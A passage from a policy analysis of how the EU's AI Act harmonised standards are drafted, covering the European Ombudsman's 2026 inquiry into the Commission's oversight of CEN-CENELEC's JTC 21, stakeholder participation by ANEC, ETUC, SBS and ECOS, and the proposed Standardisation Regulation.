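The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It complained that the quotation left out its statement that it could refuse to endorse a standard. It still maintained that the technical content was a matter for the standards organisations, but it now "fully" recognised that it had several key responsibilities, including detailed monitoring. This was a real shift, and the Commission would probably not have set out its role so fully without the inquiry.

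The Commission conceded very little on transparency. It argued that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so drafts, minutes and agendas are not part of EU law and the 2024 judgment does not cover them. It also said it had to refuse access because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission had not cited any AI Act standard at that point. It has since cited EN 18286, which settles the status of that standard but not of the minutes from its drafting.

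The Commission also refused to apply its expert-group rules to standardisation. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which in JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems and so remove expertise that the committee needs. This is a strong argument against copying the rules wholesale, but a much weaker one against Corporate Europe Observatory's specific request on conflicts that consultants name their clients, since a consultant who did so could stay on the committee. On publishing the membership or the documents, the Commission said only that somebody would first have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

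### The outcome

By the spring of 2026, the inquiry had narrowed to transparency. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, said that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and what it had done to make the process inclusive. She noted that the Court had taken no position on access to minutes or lists of participants, and asked for a meeting before 16 June on whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

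Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken "concrete steps" to keep the standards organisations accountable, and the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. These findings uphold the part of the defence about public checks.

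The Commission fared less well on transparency. Anjinho stressed the importance of openness for measures that will play a key role in applying EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards organisations' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office led with transparency when it announced the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She evidently did not think that a website and a newsletter were enough, but her suggestions are not a finding that the Commission broke any rule, and they do not establish a public right to the minutes or to the experts' affiliations.

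In the summary's only sentence about balance, the Ombudsman "noted" that the Commission is working to enhance civil society's participation. She did not find that JTC 21 was balanced or that industry dominated it, and she did not rule on whether an industry majority is a functional feature of standards. The inquiry was not well suited to settling those questions, because she was examining the Commission's conduct, while the committee belongs to two private organisations.

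## What participation has changed, and the proposed new rules

ANEC, ETUC and SBS have all worked on the AI Act standards, but no public record shows whether any of them changed a clause.

### What each organisation has done in JTC 21

ANEC's experts argued for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability in EN 18286, according to CEN-CENELEC. ANEC's task force also had nine experts in eight countries. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* lists the countries as Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, and says the experts would work at national as well as European level. This was a sensible use of the grant, because the national bodies hold the votes and the list includes three of the EU's four most populous countries. But the task force had only about one expert per national committee, and none in France.

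In October 2025, a few weeks before the public enquiry on EN 18286 opened, ANEC presented its fundamental-rights checklist for civil society groups to use when commenting on drafts at the enquiry stage.

ETUC has contributed to two standards, on risk management and quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. ETUC (2025) also reported on a workshop to inform the risk management text. Its inclusiveness newsletter had reached thirteen editions by February 2026. The newsletter gives outsiders practical help, although it cannot reproduce confidential drafts. For example, the December 2025 issue explained that people can comment at the public enquiry without belonging to a national standards body, and warned that some national consultations close before the European deadline.

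ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) also gives the response rate missing from the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. Of 195 eligible participants in JTC 21, 146 answered the inclusiveness questionnaire, and the committee has published a summary of the results on its website. The newsletter warns that the answers may not be representative. If 74 of the 146, the smallest possible majority, came from outside industry, non-industry participants could make up anywhere from 38% to 63% of all 195, depending on how many of the 49 who did not answer were also from outside industry.

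SBS probably holds the most influential post of the four, as convenor of Working Group 2, which is responsible for risk and quality management. But a convenor is supposed to bring the group to agreement and cannot simply write in what small firms want.

ECOS is the exception, with a role the Commission describes as limited. Consistent with that, ETUC's December 2025 newsletter does not name ECOS among the civil society participants at the Copenhagen plenary. JTC 21 has approved work that would suit ECOS, on guidelines and metrics for the environmental impact of AI.

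### Following EN 18286 through the vote

On 14 October 2025, Working Group 2 agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286, according to ETUC's November 2025 newsletter. The national standards bodies then rejected it in the enquiry that closed in January 2026, because too few members voted in favour and those members represented too small a share of the population. The draft also drew 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed a response to each, and the group set aside five days in London in early March for requests to reconsider those responses. The revised text passed the formal vote in June.

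Taking part in the working group therefore gave the organisations less influence than it seemed to. Everyone in the group had accepted the draft, but it failed when the national bodies voted on it, a stage at which the four organisations have no vote. But the failure reopened the text, which gave ANEC and ETUC another chance to improve it.

At least one passage changed between the October 2025 draft and a later description of the standard's scope, both given in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The later text drops "improvement" and adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk AI systems and is not specific to any sector. JTC 21 had already approved almost the same sentence for its draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, so the addition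 looks more like stock wording than a change made in response to a comment.

The draft already contained material that each of the four would welcome. It had an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights and a clause on environmental sustainability. It also allowed providers to take their size into account. A note on verification suggested consulting the people an AI system may affect, or civil society organisations on their behalf. A company selling CV-sorting software might ask a trade union how its risk controls would work for job applicants.

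None of this proves that the four organisations got these provisions included. Article 17 of the AI Act already says that a quality management system should be proportionate to the provider's size, so the drafters needed no prompting from SBS. The environmental clause is there even though ECOS seems to have played little part. The annex on consultation is also marked "informative", so a company can follow the standard without doing what the annex suggests.

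Someone who bought the draft and the final standard could see what had changed, but not who had asked for it. The minutes and working documents that might show this are not public, as noted in the complaint to the European Ombudsman. Opinions go to the national bodies that vote. To trace a change to ANEC, an outsider would need ANEC's comment, the editor's response and any later request for reconsideration. Publishing those three documents for each standard would settle much of the argument about influence, and the Ombudsman's November 2026 suggestions on transparency are at least a step towards that.

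The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That left companies just over 13 months to implement the standard before the first high-risk duties apply.

### The attempt to speed up the standards

By the autumn of 2025 the standards were so late that CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. On 30 September their Technical Boards stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. In mid-October they went further, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains:

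- Small drafting groups of "already-active experts" would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments".
- A draft that passed the public enquiry could go straight to publication without a formal vote. Any comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version of the standard.

The four organisations' best opportunity is to contest wording in the working groups. The drafting groups threatened this because the text would reach the working groups almost finished. The announcement also reserved no places in the drafting groups for Annex III organisations. Experts from ANEC or ETUC who were already active might be chosen, but newcomers could not be.

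The delay in addressing comments matters more than the loss of the formal vote, because the wording can hardly change by the time of that vote. If EN 18286 had passed its enquiry in January, CEN and CENELEC could have published it without addressing any of the 1,288 comments. Companies would have been following that version while JTC 21 worked on the next one.

MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that the objectors included the leaders of several AI standards projects, who asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process. They said that handing the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, adds that the drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias. These are among the subjects on which consumer groups and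 unions have most to say.

CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the Annex III organisations, though that does not mean the organisations agreed. The Commission supported the decision at the November plenary and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. A presentation to the Council of the EU emphasised instead that including many views takes time and that many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards. Both explanations may be right, since a committee with nearly 200 participants can still have too few who can write a usable clause on testing for bias.

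In practice, the working groups seem to have kept more of their role than the October decision implied. JTC 21's chair wrote an implementation plan that took experts' concerns into account. By February 2026, experts had been able to request reconsideration of both trustworthiness drafts, and the resulting versions were still described as the working group's. But the timetable was tight. For the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, the editor circulated a revised text in December, requests were due by 4 January, and the group dealt with them on two days that same week. This schedule favoured multinationals, which can find someone to read a draft over Christmas more easily than ETUC can.

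The pressure to finish also affected content. Working Group 2 set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks so it could complete the risk management standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026.

The measures were meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but by October only EN 18286 had been cited. ETUC's newsletters from December 2025 and February 2026 give the latest detailed account of most of the others. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228:2026* (2026) shows that the risk management draft has since gone into circulation.

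| Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft in circulation, 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | With the Commission for review before enquiry, early 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Due to go to the Commission, February 2026 |
| Bias (prEN 18283) and datasets (prEN 18284) | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
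| AI system logging (ISO/IEC 24970) | Enquiry due to close, February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Redrafting after the Commission found problems, winter 2025–26 |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |

The Commission now reviews every requested AI standard before its public enquiry. This adds a step, but it should help the four organisations, because they can raise a legal objection while the text can still be changed.

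### Four possible remedies

Almost all the critics want more money for the weaker participants. In its January 2026 presentation to committee officers, ETUC described standardisation as "pay to play" because trade unions, unlike companies, do not recover the cost of taking part by selling compliant products. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, also calls for adequate funding and simpler access.

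Money would help with the meetings and the January deadlines, but less with the votes, because influencing those would take experts in the national committees. If ETUC placed one expert in each of the 34 committees, and each spent the 300 hours a year that one JTC 21 participant spends on a single working group, the work would take 10,200 hours a year. That is about six full-time posts for AI alone, compared with the 3.6 ETUC has for overseeing all its standards work.

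Adding a category for fundamental rights would help groups such as Equinet and 5Rights, but they would face the same obstacle as ANEC and ETUC when a draft reached the national bodies.

A new regulation could go as far as giving Annex III organisations a vote, by reversing the 2022 amendment that reserves these decisions for national bodies. A more modest change would require the committee to answer every unfavourable Opinion in writing and publish both documents. ANEC still could not block a standard, but its objection and the committee's reply would be public when national bodies and the Commission made their decisions. A guaranteed place in any small drafting group would also have been useful in October 2025.

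Yeung and Shaw argue that where standards for digital products provoke significant political disagreement, the Commission should take charge by drafting common specifications, the University of Birmingham reports. An accountable public authority would then make the choices. This would also add a lot of work for the Commission, which has about a dozen officials assessing the AI drafts and would need people able to write them.

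Common specifications give the four organisations no CEN or CENELEC working group to join, so they lose the right to argue over wording as experts. The AI Act requires the Commission to consult an advisory forum that includes companies, small firms and civil society, but being consulted on a text gives them less influence than helping to draft it. ANEC might accept this trade-off if it trusted the Commission more than the committee. SBS has less reason to, because it convenes the working group.

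### The proposed Standardisation Regulation

The Commission had planned to present its reform as part of a wider overhaul of EU product law, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*. Speed was a main concern from the start. At a March hearing summarised in EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a Commission official described the revision as a core element of the EU's competitiveness strategy, and participants also discussed how to include more stakeholders.

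According to SBS, the proposal of 6 October 2026 would renumber the annex on stakeholder organisations as Annex II, so the name "Annex III organisations" would no longer fit. This matters much less than which standards the organisations' role would cover and which bodies would have to admit them.

The second point arises because the proposal allows other standards developers to be designated. The four organisations' automatic entry to working groups comes from decisions by the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which do not bind other developers. If the Commission turned to another developer for a standard on human oversight, ANEC would have to ask for an invitation unless the regulation obliged that developer to admit it. A general duty to "encourage and facilitate" participation, like the one in the present Article 5, would let the developer decide how much access to give.

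ANEC set out its position before the proposal appeared. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* describes ANEC as favouring focused amendments and opposing an overhaul. ANEC wanted the Commission to issue clearer requests and to keep final responsibility for checking standards against EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also asked for a permanent, multidisciplinary assessment team inside the Commission to replace outside consultants. The Commission already uses its own staff for this work under the AI Act, so ANEC was in effect asking it to make that arrangement permanent and extend it to other laws. ANEC also warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency.

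ECOS (2025) answered the Commission's public consultation in December 2025, ten months before the proposal, so its answer does not assess the proposed text. Balanced participation was one of the problems the consultation raised, along with speed, access to standards and the EU's influence on international work. The consultation covered only standards that support EU law or policy.

In a January 2026 presentation, which also predates the proposal, ETUC was happy with automatic access to committees but wanted the system to become more efficient, because only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. ETUC also thinks that standards should not cover some subjects, such as workforce allocation and performance management, because unions and employers negotiate over working conditions. The European Economic and Social Committee likewise wants safeguards to stop standards from interfering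 with workers' rights or collective bargaining. This objection is about what committees should decide, so a bigger grant or a vote would not meet it.

In its response to the proposal, SBS says it is concerned that its role would narrow to standards that support EU law, the same limit that the Commission had set for its consultation. Small firms also use many standards that do not support any law. For example, CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001 out for enquiry as a European standard in November 2025, although they do not intend it to give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A large customer could still require a ten-person software company to follow it. With a narrower role, SBS could lose the funding or access it needs to keep such standards workable for small firms.

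The European Parliament and the Council can still change the proposal.
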